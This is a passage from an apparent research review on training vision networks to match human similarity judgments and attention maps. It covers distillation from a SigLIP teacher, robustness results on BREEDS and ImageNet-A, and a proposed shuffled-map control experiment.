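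Human judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers used them to train a teacher model, which then generated many more simulated judgments. The teacher was the image-processing part of SigLIP, a vision-language model. The researchers adjusted the lists of numbers it uses to represent images so that they reproduced people's choices, including how uncertain people were, in an existing collection of human answers about 1,854 objects. On new sets of three objects, the teacher matched the human choice 61.7 percent of the time. The highest possible score was about 66.7 percent, because people disagree with one another.

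The teacher then sorted ImageNet photographs into broad groups. A program drew two photographs from one group and a third from another, and the teacher assigned probabilities to the three possible pairs. Other networks, the students, learned to reproduce these probabilities. Training also penalized large changes from the students' original weights, so that they would keep what they had already learned.

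To test the students, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people. The students improved most on triplets from broadly different categories. Training raised their agreement with the majority of people on these triplets from 36 to 57 percent before to 66 to 69 percent after, where guessing would give 33 percent. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others on 62 percent, so the trained students predicted the typical answer better than one person did.

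The training also changed which things a network treated as related. An ordinary vision transformer placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After this training, it placed them near other animals.

These changes made the networks more reliable on several tests:

- With only one labelled example of each category, the students did better in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten sets of pictures.
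- On BREEDS, a group of four tests in which the training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same category, all the networks improved on all four.
- On ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that models find difficult, all the networks improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

This is the best evidence here for the third premise, because the gains extend to several kinds of network and to pictures that differ from the training data. BREEDS involves a real distribution shift, since a network might learn "dog" from terriers and then have to recognise hounds. That should be easier if the network already groups dogs together.

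A stickered stop sign poses a different problem, because the network was trained on stop signs but part of this one is covered or changed. A network that has learned that stop signs are more like other road signs than like billboards might avoid a very strange answer, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at telling a stop sign from a yield sign. ImageNet-A contains many kinds of difficulty, so a higher score on it doesn't show which errors became rarer.

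The results also reveal little about whether the students used different evidence in the image, since the training rewarded only the grouping. The lizards moved away from plants, which suggests that colour and background came to matter less, but a network could produce the same move by learning that scaly green things belong with animals.

The teacher was itself a powerful model, so its students might have improved by copying its general knowledge, without any help from human judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained a control network in a similar way but without the human alignment. When the two networks gave different answers for a triplet, people tended to agree with the human-aligned one, and every participant agreed with it more often than with the control. The human judgments evidently made the network's judgments more like people's. The human judgments can also be credited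 with the gains on BREEDS and ImageNet-A only if the aligned network beats the same control on those tests.

### Stickers, fences and shuffled maps

The studies that used ClickMe maps come closest to the second premise's idea of relying on the same evidence as people, but they did not measure errors on stickered signs or hidden objects.

| Study | Stickers | Partly hidden objects | Unusual context | Control |
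|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, *Learning what and where to attend* | Not tested | A few example maps, no accuracy | Not tested | Boxes drawn around the human maps |
| Fel and colleagues | Not tested | Pictures that showed only the most useful parts | Not tested | Same training without the harmonizer, for two networks |
| Linsley and colleagues, *Adversarial Alignment* | Not tested, only changes to the whole picture | Not tested | Not tested | Same training without the harmonizer, for four networks |

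The pictures that showed only part of an object resemble partly hidden objects, but they always kept the part that people find most useful. A branch is just as likely to cover that part as any other. The harmonizer could even make a network worse at coping with a branch or a sticker. If an ordinary network recognises a monkey from its face, body and surroundings, and a harmonised one relies almost entirely on the face, something in front of the face will impair the harmonised network more. Similarly, a sticker on a speed limit sign does the most damage when it covers the digit, which is where a person would look.

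The harmonizer is most likely to help with objects in unusual contexts. The harmonised transformer's maps showed that it relied much less on the background, so it should have less trouble recognising a cow on a beach. It might also lose some accuracy on small or blurred objects, as DenseNet did in the tests by Bomatter and colleagues, because the setting is often good evidence of what an object is. Both predictions would be straightforward to test with existing pictures.

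None of the three studies trained a network on shuffled maps, pairing each photograph with the map of another. This control matters because adding a penalty can improve a network for reasons unrelated to the human data behind the penalty. Many training methods include penalties that keep a network from fitting its training pictures too closely, an effect called regularisation. Human maps consist of smooth patches near the centre of the picture. A network that learns to produce any smooth, central map may become less sensitive to stray pixels and backgrounds, whether or not the patch falls on the monkey's face.

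Comparing a harmonised network with one trained the same way but without the map penalty can't separate these possibilities. The boxes in the ClickMe study provide more evidence, because they were less detailed maps and didn't produce the same gain. But they came from human maps of the same photographs, and the researchers used them with the mask, not the harmonizer.

A better experiment would train three copies of a network on the same photographs, one without maps, one with the correct human maps and one with the maps shuffled so that they belong to the wrong pictures. Suppose the copies identified 60, 70 and 68 percent of stickered signs correctly, in that order. The correct maps would appear to add ten points, but the shuffled maps would add eight, so only two points would depend on the match between picture and map. If the scores were 60, 70 and 60, the whole gain would depend on that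 match.

Shuffled maps can teach a network to ignore the object, which might lower its score and make the correct maps look better than they are. A fourth copy could therefore train on outlines of each object, made without asking anyone which parts matter. If it did as well as the copy trained on human maps, those maps would have helped by showing the network where the object is, not by teaching it to see the object as people do.
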